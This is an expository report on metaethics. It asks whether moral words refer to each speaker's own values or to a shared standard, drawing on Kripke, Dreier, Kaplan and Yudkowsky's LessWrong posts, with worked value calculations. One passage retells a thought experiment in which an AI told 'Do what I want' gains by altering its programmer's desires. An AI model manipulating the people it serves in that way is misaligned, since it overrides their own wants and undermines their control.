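# What "morality" refers to: one agent's own values or a structure that people share

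## The question and the concepts it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies moral thought and language, including what moral words mean, whether moral facts exist, and how anyone could know them. It covers what it means to call an act right, while normative ethics covers which acts are right. The question of what "morality" refers to belongs to metaethics. The word may refer to something about the speaker's values, or to one thing that all speakers have in common.

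A doctor tells a dying patient that she will probably recover, so that her last weeks are calm. Ana says that the lie was right, and Ben says that it was not. If "right" refers to the same thing when each of them says it, they contradict each other and at most one of them is correct. But the word might work like "here". Two people on the telephone can say "it's raining here" and "it isn't raining here" without conflict, because "here" refers to a different town for each. If "right" also refers to something different for each speaker, Ana and Ben may both be telling the truth, and their apparent contradiction comes from using one word for two things.

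Asking people about their moral beliefs will not settle the question. Luke Muehlhauser's *What is Metaethics?* (2011) separates the study of morality from the anthropology of moral belief. An anthropologist can record that Ana approves of the lie and Ben does not, without having a view on whether either is mistaken.

### Terminal and instrumental values

Many moral quarrels are about facts rather than the meaning of words. For example, Ana may think that patients in this state never find out, while Ben thinks that they usually do and die frightened. To set such cases aside, we need a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about metaethics on the forum LessWrong, explains in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent wants only because of what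 it leads to.

His example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. A small decision model pulls them apart. A utility function U scores each outcome, here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. A probability function P gives the chance of each outcome o under each action a. The expected utility of an action is then

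EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o.

If the man believes that his sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, giving her the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it to her. If he instead believed that penicillin would make her worse, with the two chances reversed, the scores would be reversed too, and he would fight to keep the drug away from her. U would stay the same, because it covers his sister's life, and the penicillin matters to him only through P.

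The man can value his sister's life for its own sake, and not only on condition of what follows from it, even though he would not save her if doing so somehow destroyed the Earth. In the model, an outcome includes everything that happens, and her survival is one term in the score of the whole. Other terms can outweigh her survival without turning it into a means.

Yudkowsky does not claim that people have a tidy utility function. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, although the first usually depends on the second plus a theory about crime. People have to work out their own terminal values by considering cases, and they often get them wrong. So it is safer to speak of a value structure, meaning whatever in an agent implements its terminal values, however messy. Ana's value structure is V_A and Ben's is V_B. The rest of this report assumes that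 they agree about every fact concerning the doctor and the patient. V_A gives more weight to sparing people distress, V_B gives more to honesty, and no further medical information will change either of their minds.

### Words, referents and what connects them

The referent of a word is the thing it picks out, so the referent of "snow" is the snow itself, not the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains reference through truth. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing his name with "John McCain" makes the sentence false. The difference must come from the names, and the natural explanation is that they stand for different men. On the standard treatment, a phrase such as "is a Democrat" also stands for something, namely a function, which is a rule that takes a person and returns "true" or "false".

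If "is right" refers to anything, we can treat it in the same way, as standing for a rule that takes an act and returns a verdict. The noun "morality" then names the structure behind the verdicts. If "morality" refers to V_A when Ana uses the word, then her "right" is true of exactly the acts that V_A favours, including the doctor's lie.

Two expressions can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but people needed astronomy to discover this. So although "right" does not sound like a synonym of "favoured by my values", that is weak evidence that the two refer to different things.

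A semantic theory specifies what a word refers to, and a metasemantic theory explains what makes it refer to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these tasks to those of an anthropologist studying table manners in a distant community. She can record which acts count as rude, and she can also ask what it is about these people that makes them subject to this set of manners rather than another. A complete list of the rules would not answer her second question. The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics", and such confusion is fairly common in debates about "right".

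Suppose two theorists agree that "right", as Ana uses it, refers to whatever reduces suffering. One thinks this is because reducing suffering is what Ana cares about most. The other thinks it is because English speakers have long applied the word to such acts, and that what Ana cares about is irrelevant. They agree on the semantics of Ana's word but not on its metasemantics, so they will disagree about what the word refers to when the speaker cares about something else. Schroeter and Schroeter's *Metasemantics and Metaethics* lists many kinds of facts that philosophers have proposed to explain what a speaker's word refers to: her habits of thought and motivation, her linguistic community, her physical surroundings, human nature, natural selection, even irreducible facts about morality itself. Whichever facts a theorist chooses, he still has to show how they connect to a particular person's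 use of the word.

On one view, which we can call speaker-fixed reference, a moral word refers to what it does because of the values of the person using it. This is a metasemantic claim. The idea of a rigid designator helps answer the separate question of whether this view makes moral talk into talk about the speaker.

### Rigid designation

The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, calls an expression a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world, meaning every way things might have gone. The phrase "the tallest person in the world" is not rigid, because it would have designated someone else if someone else had been the tallest.

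"Water" seems to work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* notes that philosophers frequently count "water" and other words for natural kinds as rigid. Water is in fact H₂O. Suppose rivers and lakes had instead contained another clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up, which Hilary Putnam, who made the example famous, called XYZ. If "water" is rigid, we should say that the rivers would have held no water, not that water would have been XYZ. A rigid word refers to what it actually picks out, even when a speaker uses it to describe how things might have been.

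A description can help fix what a rigid word refers to without becoming part of the word's meaning. In Kripke's example, someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. He knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But he can also truly say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. That would be nonsense if "one metre" meant "the length of the stick", since nothing can be longer than its own length. He used the stick to fix the reference of "one metre", and the phrase then refers to that length even in situations where the stick has a different one. Values might fix the reference of "right" in a similar way, but that needs a separate argument.

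A word is rigid if, used in a given way, it keeps its referent across possible situations. Readers regularly mistake this for the claim that everyone who utters the same sound refers to the same thing. Kripke says he is concerned with what a word stands for "as used in our language" when we talk about other situations, whatever the people in those situations might mean by it. People might have used the words "two plus two equals four" to say that seven is even, but that does not make it doubtful that two plus two equals four. Two people can also share a name without affecting its rigidity. Kripke uses "Aristotle" for the philosopher, though he knows that the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had the same given name. One can ask of each use separately whether the name is rigid.

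Rigidity concerns what one speaker's word designates across possible situations, so it doesn't determine whether two speakers' words designate the same thing. Ana's "right" and Ben's "right" could both be rigid and still designate different things.

### One-place and two-place words

Whether a building is on the left side of the road depends on which way the traveller is going, so "on the left" needs both a building and a direction. A person who forgets the direction may look for something in the building itself that makes it "on the left".

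In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of Fred, who draws pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred assumes that the monster would find her attractive because she is attractive. He treats attractiveness as a one-place function, which takes only the thing being looked at, when it is a two-place function that also takes an admirer.

Yudkowsky considers another description of Fred equally valid, in which "attractive" is a one-place word but Fred and the monster use it for different functions. One could write out Fred's function in terms of skin texture, figure, clothing and so on, without mentioning Fred. His function gives the woman a score of 5, and the monster's gives her 0.01. Once the two functions are distinguished, Fred and the monster can agree on both scores, though each still acts on a different one.

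The two descriptions fit together by means of a device that programmers call currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Give a two-place function only one of its inputs, and what comes back is a new function waiting for the other. Addition takes two numbers; feed it a 2 and it becomes the one-place function "add 2 to". In the same way, a two-place rightness that takes a person and an act turns, when it receives Ana, into a one-place function that takes acts alone:

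- Right(Ana, the lie) = true, and Right(Ben, the lie) = false.
- Right_A(the lie) = true, and Right_B(the lie) = false.

On the first line, "right" is short for "right for someone", so a sentence that doesn't specify the person is incomplete. On the second line, the sentence is complete, because Ana's word expresses a definite function of acts rather than meaning "right for Ana". Which function it expresses depends on how the word became attached to her values. Ben can compute Right_A and agree that the lie satisfies it, but he may be unmoved because he doesn't use Right_A to guide his actions.

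The notation cannot show which of these functions the English word "right" expresses, or whether Ana and Ben have both been trying to apply some other one-place function.

### Positions on moral words

Moral realists hold that "right" refers to a real property, the same one for every competent speaker, and that some acts have it. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, so the same claim can be true by one standard and false by another. Error theorists hold that moral words are meant to refer to a property, but that nothing has it. Expressivists hold that people use moral words to express their attitudes or motives, not to describe acts.

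Schroeter and Schroeter also distinguish relativism from contextualism, the view that what a moral word refers to depends on the context in which someone uses it, much as it does for "here". In everyday speech, "relativism" covers both. Speaker-fixed reference is closer to contextualism because it lets Ana's word and Ben's word refer to different things.

Each view explains the quarrel over the doctor differently. For the realist, either Ana or Ben is wrong about the lie, which is what most people would say. But Schroeter and Schroeter point out that if two people disagreed radically and persistently about which things are chairs, we would normally conclude that they meant different things by "chair", and the realist has to explain why the same reasoning fails for "right". For the expressivist, Ana and Ben clash much as people do when one cheers and the other boos. An error theorist need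 not call every moral sentence false, as Muehlhauser points out in a note correcting his own summary, because "murder is not wrong" is true if nothing is wrong. By the same reasoning, Ben's "the lie was not right" is true, but only because nothing is right, which is not a reason Ben would welcome.

The candidates for what "right" and "morality" refer to are these:

- The speaker's own values: V_A when Ana talks, V_B when Ben does.
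- Values that human beings share, if they share enough of them, so that Ana and Ben have a common referent in spite of their quarrel.
- Something independent of what anyone values, which Ana and Ben could both be wrong about.
- Nothing, either because no act has the property that moral words are meant to pick out or because picking out a property was never their job.

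## How a word becomes a label for one agent's values

If "right" refers to V_A when Ana says it, something must connect the word to V_A. That connection needs explaining, because she learned the word from other people, and none of them taught it to her by pointing at her values.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Bedrock of Morality*, describes the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. They would split a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19, and he uses "p-right" for their word for such an act. Humans and Pebblesorters can agree that splitting the heap is p-right and that it isn't right, and the Pebblesorters will still split it. Yudkowsky sides with the human standard "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". Some readers objected that a Pebblesorter could say the same about "p-right", and that the honest name for the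 human standard was "h-right". In the comments under the post, two readers then tried to work out what a speaker's "right" refers to.

### "Eudaimonia is right"

They used the sentence "eudaimonia is right", where "eudaimonia" is the ancient Greek word for a flourishing life. If Ana asserts this sentence, then according to one of the readers, her brain contains a structure S1 tagged "right" and a structure S2 tagged "eudaimonia". Whenever her brain treats something as a case of S2, it also treats it as having the property S1. If she classes an afternoon with old friends as part of a flourishing life, she also classes it as right.

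The other reader restated this as a claim about sets:

if x ∈ S2, then x ∈ S1, for every x.

The claim is that whatever falls under "eudaimonia" (flourishing) also falls under "right". It would still be true if keeping an awkward promise were right without being part of anyone's flourishing, but a single case of flourishing that wasn't right would make it false.

The version about Ana's brain describes what happens when she makes the assertion, while the restatement in terms of sets gives what she asserts. Her brain could move from "eudaimonia" to "right" every time, and the assertion could still be false. For example, a man's life might flourish because he has forgotten the children he abandoned, and his life wouldn't be right. The link between her tags explains why she says the sentence, but we can't tell whether it is true until we know what decides which things belong in S1, and the two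 readers gave different answers to that question.

### A fixed concept or a speaker's values

On what we can call the fixed-concept account, "right" works like "prime". The concept of a prime number includes 2, 3, 5 and 7 and excludes 4, 6, 8 and 9, whether or not anyone likes those numbers. In the same way, the concept of rightness includes eudaimonia and excludes murder, and heaps of pebbles are mostly irrelevant to it. Human beings value the things it includes, but that is a separate fact about them. It explains why they have a short word for the concept, but not why murder falls outside it.

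The reader who defended this account tested it on the Babyeaters, another imaginary species, whose members value eating their own young. On this account, "What the Babyeaters value is right" means that eating babies belongs to the set of things "right" refers to. That set excludes murder, so the sentence is false, however sincerely the Babyeaters value the practice.

*By Which It May Be Judged* uses arithmetic to argue that a word can refer to something that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes and isn't a physical object. If a table holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three, the product of the two numbers is 6, even though the 6 is not a physical part of the table or the apples. On this picture, when we call an act right, we compare it with an abstract standard, much as we compare the heaps with a number. This removes one reason to doubt that such a referent could exist, but it doesn't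 tell us which standard "right" refers to, since people can define any number of abstract standards, including p-rightness.

The other reader's account is a plain case of speaker-fixed reference. A structure in the speaker's head, S3, implements her terminal values. It might contain eudaimonia or Hungarian goulash, and she may not know what is in it. She attaches the label "morality" to S3, whatever it turns out to be. A second speaker attaches the same label to S4, the structure that implements his own terminal values. The two mean the same thing by "morality" if S3 and S4 are close enough, but otherwise they may mean different things. Which words they should use after they notice the difference is a separate choice.

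On this account, Ana's values can fix what her word "right" refers to, much as the length of the stick in Kripke's example fixes what "one metre" refers to. The word does not have to mean "what I value". It can refer to the things those values favour, such as comfort for the dying and honest speech.

Both accounts let two speakers use "right" for different things, because the defender of the fixed concept also thought that a word describes whatever its speaker has in mind. In a language where "leg" covers tails, "dogs have five legs" is true, though dogs' bodies are no different. Similarly, the same defender allowed that "murder is right" would be true if the speaker's "right" stood for something that endorsed murder. On the fixed-concept account, the speaker's concept determines what her word refers to, whereas on speaker-fixed reference, it is whatever in her implements her terminal values.

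For most people, the things the word "morality" covers and the things they care about may well coincide. They differ in someone who has learned the word but doesn't care about what it covers. A third reader argued that a sociopath who calls it good to kill people makes no moral judgement at all, because he isn't thinking about anyone's wellbeing. The defender of the view that the word refers to the speaker's own values replied that the sociopath does make a moral judgement, but one that differs from other people's.

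Each reply has a drawback. People call sociopaths immoral even when they are very good at getting what they want. Speaker-fixed reference can accommodate that, since Ana judges the sociopath by her values, not his. A man who says "I know it's wrong and I don't care" is a harder case. He seems to understand what he is saying. But if his "wrong" refers to what his own terminal values disfavour, and his values favour the act, then he has said something false. A defender can answer that he means "what other people call wrong". That may be true of some such men, but someone could insist that he means exactly what everyone else means. The fixed-concept account can accept his statement as true, but it must then explain how his word became attached to a standard he doesn't care about. The obvious explanation is that he learned the word from other people, in which case what it refers to no longer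 depends only on what is in his head.

### The example of Ana and Ben

A small calculation shows what each account implies about particular sentences. Let w be the effect of an act on people's welfare and h its honesty, with negative numbers for harm and deception. Ana's values weigh welfare three times as heavily as honesty, and Ben's do the reverse:

V_A = 3w + h

V_B = w + 3h

Under either standard, an act is right if its score is above zero. The white lie in this table is the doctor's reassurance to the dying patient.

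| Act | w | h | Score by V_A | Score by V_B | "It is right", said by Ana | "It is right", said by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind truth | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | true | true |
| White lie | 2 | −1 | 5 | −1 | true | false |
| Cruel lie | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | false | false |
| Painful truth | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | false | true |

The last two columns assume speaker-fixed reference. When Ana says "the white lie is right", her sentence is true because the act scores 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 by her standard. The same sentence is false when Ben says it, because the act scores 2 − 3 = −1 by his standard, so he speaks truly when he says "the white lie is not right". Each of them can speak truly about all four acts while rejecting two of the other's sentences.

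Whether a general claim is true also depends on who says it. "Whatever improves people's welfare is right" has the same form as "eudaimonia is right". Of these four acts, the kind truth and the white lie improve welfare. Both score above zero for Ana, so the claim is true when she says it. It is false when Ben says it, because the white lie does not score above zero for him. "Whatever is honest is right" is true when Ben says it but false when Ana does, because the painful truth does not score above zero for her.

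Ana and Ben also both call the kind truth right and give it the same score, but they reach that score differently. Ana gets 3 points from welfare and 1 from honesty, while Ben gets 1 from welfare and 3 from honesty. Their verdicts differ only when an act is good on one count and bad on the other, and neither count is more than three times as large as the other. If they had discussed only kind truths and cruel lies, they would have agreed about every act and had no reason to suspect that they had attached the word to different structures.

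Suppose instead that the fixed-concept account is correct and "right" stands for 2w + h, whoever says it and whatever they value. The four acts then score 3, 3, −3 and −1. Ben is wrong about the white lie and the painful truth, but all of Ana's verdicts are correct, so these acts can't show whether her word refers to V_A or to the fixed concept. The two accounts differ on a fifth act, in which the doctor forges test results to support his story, at w = 2 and h = −5. V_A gives this 6 − 5 = 1, so on speaker-fixed reference "the forgery is right" is true when Ana says it. The fixed concept gives it 4 − 5 = −1, so on that account she is mistaken.

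Ana's word refers to the same thing under both accounts only if her values match the concept. For this to be true of every speaker, everyone's values must match the concept, so Ana's values must also match Ben's. If everyone's values were alike, no list of their moral verdicts could show which account was right, because what they value would fit both.

### One word with two referents

The defender of speaker-fixed reference compared "right" with "rubber", which means an eraser in British usage and a condom in American usage. A British speaker and an American can go for years without trouble, until one asks the other to fetch a box of rubbers. "Rubbers help prevent pregnancy" is true when the American says it and false when the British speaker does. The quickest fix is to replace the word with two unambiguous ones. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* takes a similar approach to the question of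 whether an unheard falling tree makes a "sound", separating vibrations in the air from experiences in the brain.

For Ana and Ben, the repair replaces "right" with "scores above zero by V_A" and "scores above zero by V_B". Both of them can then accept every score in the table, just as Fred and the monster could accept theirs.

The comparison shows that a word can have different referents for different speakers, so the same sentence can be true from one and false from another without either being mistaken about the world. But it gives limited support to speaker-fixed reference, because the customs of each community determine what "rubber" refers to, whatever a speaker's personal values. An American who has no use for contraceptives still refers to them when he uses the word, and he can't make it refer to erasers by caring about tidy drawings. If "right" worked in the same way, Ana and Ben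 would refer to the same thing whenever they belonged to the same community, even though their values differ. The claim that each speaker's values determine the referent therefore needs a separate argument.

The defender of the fixed concept did not think the ambiguity mattered much. If someone else uses "morality" for a structure that endorses murder, murder is still wrong, and you should still lock up murderers. You are the one asking what you should do, so only your own use of the word is relevant to your question. The reply was that other people's values can be relevant to your question even if their use of the word isn't.

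### Values that include someone else's values

Suppose Ana does not care whether the world contains Gorgonzola, but she does care whether Ben's preferences are satisfied. Then she has a reason to want there to be Gorgonzola if Ben wants it, and no reason if he doesn't. Her terminal value is that Ben gets what he wants. The cheese matters to her only as a means to that, just as penicillin mattered to the man with the sick sister only because it might save her.

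Ana's choices now depend on Ben's preferences. If he stops liking Gorgonzola, she should stop buying it, although nothing in her value structure has changed. She might also care that Ben gets what he wants only while he is alive. His death would then end her interest in the cheese, again without changing what she terminally values.

None of this makes Ana's "right" refer to what Ben's does. To see why, suppose each of them now gives the other's original score half the weight of their own:

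Ana: V_A + ½V_B = 3.5w + 2.5h

Ben: V_B + ½V_A = 2.5w + 3.5h

Ben's score for the white lie rises from −1 to 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so his verdict changes, because the act matters enough to Ana. They still disagree about the painful truth, which scores −1 for Ana and 1 for Ben, because they apply different standards even after taking each other into account. If they use a weight c in place of ½, Ana's standard is (3 + c)w + (1 + 3c)h and Ben's is (1 + 3c)w + (3 + c)h. These are the same only when 3 + c = 1 + 3c, which means that c = 1 and each counts the other's original values exactly as much as their own. On speaker-fixed reference, their words would then refer to the same thing, but this would be because their values had become identical, which is a much stronger condition than caring about each other.

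Concern for others can also be empty. If Ana valued only the satisfaction of Ben's values, and Ben valued only the satisfaction of Ana's, neither would have a reason to buy any cheese. These two conditions require only that V_A and V_B be the same, and any structure would satisfy them. At least one of the two has to care about something else before either has a reason to act.

The defender of the fixed concept accepted that a person's values might include a term for other people's values, but considered this a matter for ethics rather than metaethics. That seems correct as far as reference goes. Whether V_A includes Ben's preferences, like whether it includes honesty, is a question about what V_A contains, and doesn't affect how the word became attached to V_A. But if Ben's word "right" refers to what he values, and Ana cares whether he gets what he values, then she needs to know what he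 calls right when she decides what to do.

Two people's choices can depend on each other even without any such concern. Suppose a powerful agent will bring about everything Ana values if and only if she makes no effort to bring it about herself. By her own values, she should then not try. So even if Ana knew every outcome her values favour, she would also need to know how other agents would respond before she could tell which acts are right. The scores in the table avoid this complication because they apply to acts directly.

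### When the structure is incoherent

So far V_A has been a tidy formula. The reader who introduced S3 doubted that real value structures are so tidy, and allowed that S3 might contain mutually exclusive states of the world. In that case, what would the label refer to?

An agent can want things that can't be had together and still reach a single verdict, as long as the structure contains a settled way of weighing them. In the case of the white lie, Ana cannot have both comfort and honesty, but V_A weighs the two and returns a score of 5. Suppose instead that she has no settled way of weighing them. At a patient's bedside she judges by 3w + h, and when she helps to draft the hospital's rules she judges by w + 3h. She never notices the switch, and neither pattern is more hers than the other. The white lie scores 5 in the first setting and −1 in the second, so her values don't give a single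 verdict on it.

A theorist could say that Ana's word "right" covers only the acts that both patterns favour. "The kind truth is right" would then be true, "the cruel lie is right" would be false, and "the white lie is right" would be neither. That fits someone whose values conflict, but Ana may be quite sure that the last sentence is true when she is at the bedside and quite sure that it is false in the committee room. A theorist could instead let the setting decide what the word refers to. Ana could then affirm and deny the same sentence in one afternoon without making a mistake, which is hard to accept if she thinks she is asking the same question in both rooms. Or the word could refer to the values Ana would have after noticing the conflict and resolving it, provided that there is only one way she would resolve it.

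Some structures can't be expressed as scores at all. Suppose Ana prefers telling the white lie to telling the painful truth, telling the painful truth to saying nothing, and saying nothing to telling the white lie. If we write s for the score of each act, we need

s(lie) > s(truth) > s(silence) > s(lie),

which would make the lie's score greater than itself. No numbers can do this. Ana's "better than" could still refer to something, since she has a definite preference between any two of these acts. But "the best thing to do" would refer to none of them, because for each act there is another that she prefers.

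Even on the fixed-concept account, Ana's concept of "right" may be as unsettled as her values if it consists only of intuitions that give different answers at the bedside and in the committee room. The account seems safer because a muddle in her values is not automatically a muddle in the concept her word expresses. But its defender granted that a speaker may have only a fuzzy, intuitive definition of "right" in mind, without full access to it. "Prime", by contrast, has a definition that sorts every whole number greater than 1, including numbers nobody has ever thought about.

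## Whether right and wrong change when the speaker's values change

Simple subjectivism is the view that when Ana calls an act right, she means that it is what she wants. This explains why people tend to do what they call right, but it gives strange results when someone's wants change. Suppose a pill would make Ana want to kill people. If "right" means "what I want", she can conclude in advance that killing would be right once she had taken it. But most people would refuse the pill because it might turn them into murderers, and they would think the murders wrong even though the pill would make them want to commit them.

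Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, instead uses "right" to mean one particular function of situations. Its result depends on whether the child lived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. The function doesn't take a person as an input, so what he wants doesn't affect the result. He imagines that after taking the pill he would want to kill people, and perhaps would. But his victims would be just as dead, so killing them would still be wrong. He says that something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

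He uses remainders to show how a brain can compute a property that isn't a fact about the brain. In his example, people's brains automatically register the remainder left after dividing a group of objects by five. A group of 17 would strike them as having something in common with a group of 2, even if they couldn't count. If we added a pill that made their brains divide by seven instead, the group of 17 would remind them of a group of 3, but 17 divided by five would still leave 2.

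The function also applies to taking the pill, because Yudkowsky holds that value passes back from an outcome to whatever causes it, as it did from the sister's life to the penicillin. Suppose someone offers Ana a milder pill that would give her Ben's values, and she knows that she will later have to choose between a white lie and a painful truth. Without the pill she will tell the lie, which scores 5 by V_A, and with it she will tell the truth, which scores −2, so the pill makes the outcome 7 points worse by her present standard. A simple subjectivist can say that taking the pill is wrong because Ana doesn't want to take it, but can't say that it would lead her to act wrongly.

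### The two calculators

If the goal is for people to have whatever they want, one way to achieve it is to change what they want. *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that follows the principle "Do what I want". It assigns a score of 20 to a future in which its programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and 60 to one in which he strongly wants Y and has 30 units. If X is scarce and Y is something plentiful, such as iron atoms, the AI does best by making the programmer want Y. Ignoring the strength of his desires doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would still have a motive to make him want whatever it could most reliably supply. Nor can the AI leave him unaltered, since even talking to him alters him. Yudkowsky points out that people don't judge the future in this way. If they did, they would welcome a change that made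 them want something easy to supply.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and explained why by comparing two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first is meant to calculate 2 + 3. The correct answer is 5, even if a fault makes it display something else. The second is meant to calculate what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so if it displays 9, then 9 is correct.

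On Yudkowsky's view, people are like the calculator that computes the sum. Someone deciding what to do asks how to keep her friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, among many other things. She doesn't ask what she is going to decide, since any decision would then be correct. When she says "I should X", she means X answers her question, even if she could never write the question out in full.

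The comparison is a little unfair to Ord, because his formula does allow for mistakes. Someone who gives a friend poison, thinking it is medicine, wouldn't have attempted this if she had been fully informed. Ord's formula is more like a calculator whose correct answer is whatever it would display if nobody had pressed a wrong key. The calculator can display a wrong answer, but the correct one still depends on its wiring. If the wiring adds 1 to every sum, the correct answer for 2 + 3 is 6. Similarly, full information would correct Ana's false beliefs, but the murder pill needn't give her any. She might know everything about her victims and still attempt to kill them, and Ord's formula would then imply that she should.

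One could repair Ord's formula by asking what Ana would attempt if she were fully informed and kept the values she has now. This gives the verdict Yudkowsky wants about the pill. The two views could then agree about every act in every situation, although one is about what Ana would attempt and the other about whether people get hurt.

### When an argument changes someone's values

Changing one's values in response to a moral argument is different from changing them by taking a pill. In *The Meaning of Right*, the function includes both the speaker's present values and the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them. He can therefore regard his present values as an approximation to the ones he would have after hearing every argument, so far as there is a coherent answer to what those would be.

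Whether a change in Ana's values changes what she refers to by "right" therefore depends on what caused it. Suppose she says that the white lie is right, and later comes to weigh welfare and honesty exactly as Ben does. If a pill caused the change, her word has a new referent, so her earlier statement was true and her present statement that the lie is not right is also true. If she changed her mind because of an argument that her original standard counted as a good one, and no further argument would have changed it back, her earlier statement was false, because "right" already referred to the standard she would reach after hearing the arguments.

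Yudkowsky's own example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery. On this account, people who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were mistaken if the arguments against slavery would have persuaded them by their own standards. But if their descendants came to oppose slavery through a process more like a slow-acting pill that changes values, the account has the uncomfortable implication that the slaveholders may have been speaking truly, in their own sense of "right".

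It isn't always easy to tell whether someone was persuaded by an argument or changed by something that works more like a pill. A speech might change Ana's mind partly because of its reasons and partly because the speaker is charming. Yudkowsky allows that arguments can change even what people count as a moral argument, as long as everything develops from a particular starting point. So Ana's original framework has to determine which influences count, and it may not be definite enough to do so.

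### Values that fix the referent without being part of the meaning

A philosopher who commented on Yudkowsky's posts restated the view as two claims:

- "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods outside the speaker's mind, such as other people's survival.
- "Right" means this because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after some suitable idealisation, which corrects the speaker's present values for ignorance, error and unheard arguments.

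The first claim belongs to semantics and the second to metasemantics. On this reading, the speaker's desires determine what "right" refers to, much as the metre bar in Paris once determined the length of a metre. People misunderstand Yudkowsky when they take those desires to be part of the word's meaning.

The philosopher then imagined having a serial killer's desires. Murder would still be wrong, he said, because we describe imaginary situations in the language we actually speak. But a version of him with those desires would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" is true. If the two of them argued about murder, they would mean different things by "right" and "wrong".

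He saw several advantages in the view. It doesn't recommend giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. It fits ordinary moral talk better than simple subjectivism does, since people who condemn a murder are usually talking about the victim and not about themselves. It also needs no moral facts beyond those of the natural world. But he didn't accept the view, and thought that someone who wanted to avoid such further facts would do better to be an error theorist.

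Another reader complained that the philosopher's summary left out the computation. This reader understood "right" to stand for a process of working through and reconciling intuitions, which might eventually yield something like "promotes X, Y and Z". The philosopher replied that this gives people more room for mistakes along the way but doesn't change the basic structure of the theory.

The table applies the reading to the doctor's white lie, which V_A favours and V_B does not. The pill gives Ana Ben's values and leaves the lie and its effects unchanged. Each entry shows whether "the white lie is right" is true when the speaker in that row says it about the situation in that column. After taking the pill, Ana can still describe the situation without it as a way things might have gone.

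| Speaker | "Right" means "what I want": no pill | "Right" means "what I want": pill | Fixed referent: no pill | Fixed referent: pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before the pill | true | false | true | true |
| Ana after the pill | true | false | false | false |
| Ben | false | false | false | false |

With a fixed referent, the entries within each row are the same, because what a speaker calls right doesn't depend on what anyone wants in the situation described. But the rows differ from each other, since "The white lie is right" is true of both situations when Ana says it before the pill and false of both when she says it afterwards.

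Simple subjectivism has the opposite pattern, because the entries vary within each of Ana's rows but her two rows are identical. Both before and after the pill, she can say that the lie is right in the situation where she wants it and not right in the situation where she doesn't. Fixing the referent therefore removes the variation between situations, but it makes Ana's later use of the word differ from her earlier use.

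After taking the pill, Ana can also defend having taken it. By V_B, the painful truth scores 2 and the white lie scores −1, so the pill improved the outcome by 3 points. Her claim that taking it was right is just as true as her earlier claim that taking it would be wrong.

### Moral words modelled on "I"

Philosophers have defended similar views by comparing moral words with indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now". Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that an indexical's meaning stays the same, but what it designates depends partly on facts about the utterance.

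The philosopher David Kaplan accounted for this by distinguishing between character and content. The character of a word is a function that takes a context, including the speaker, time and place, and returns a content. For "I", the content is the person speaking:

character of "I": Ana speaking → Ana; Ben speaking → Ben.

Once the context has supplied a word's content, that content stays the same when the speaker describes other situations. If Ana says "I might have been a nurse", she is talking about Ana, not about whoever might have been speaking if things had gone differently.

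Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, describes how this works for moral words. The relevant feature of the context is the speaker's moral system, which he treats as a formal object that determines what each moral word applies to in every possible world. For Ana and Ben we get:

character of "right": Ana speaking → scoring above zero by V_A; Ben speaking → scoring above zero by V_B.

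This gives the fixed-referent half of the table. The speaker's moral system determines the row, and the situation she describes determines the entry in that row.

Dreier had defended a theory of this kind in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), mainly because it explains the link between moral judgement and motivation. Internalism is the thesis that accepting a moral judgement logically requires having a motivating reason. This is easy to explain if "right" gets its content from the speaker's own motives. After the pill, Ana both calls the painful truth right and is inclined to tell it. If her word still referred to what V_A favours, she could judge an act right without being inclined to do it. The theory can therefore explain the link because her two rows differ.

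The theory doesn't require any special moral properties. Dreier imagines Alastair, a committed utilitarian, who says it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person. Alastair attributes to the imprisonment the property that no available alternative would produce more happiness, and we could describe that property without moral words. His claim counts as a moral statement because of the way he thinks and talks about the property. Dreier compares this with saying "it rained yesterday". Someone could report the same fact by giving the date, so the word "yesterday" is indexical but the fact is not.

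The way someone thinks of a fact can affect what she does. In an example from Perry, Jane tells Fred she is leaving because the Promotion Committee meets now. "The committee meets at noon on Wednesday" seems to state the same fact, but it wouldn't explain why she is leaving. On Dreier's view, thinking of an act as "right" could similarly affect what someone does, even when "right" refers to an ordinary property.

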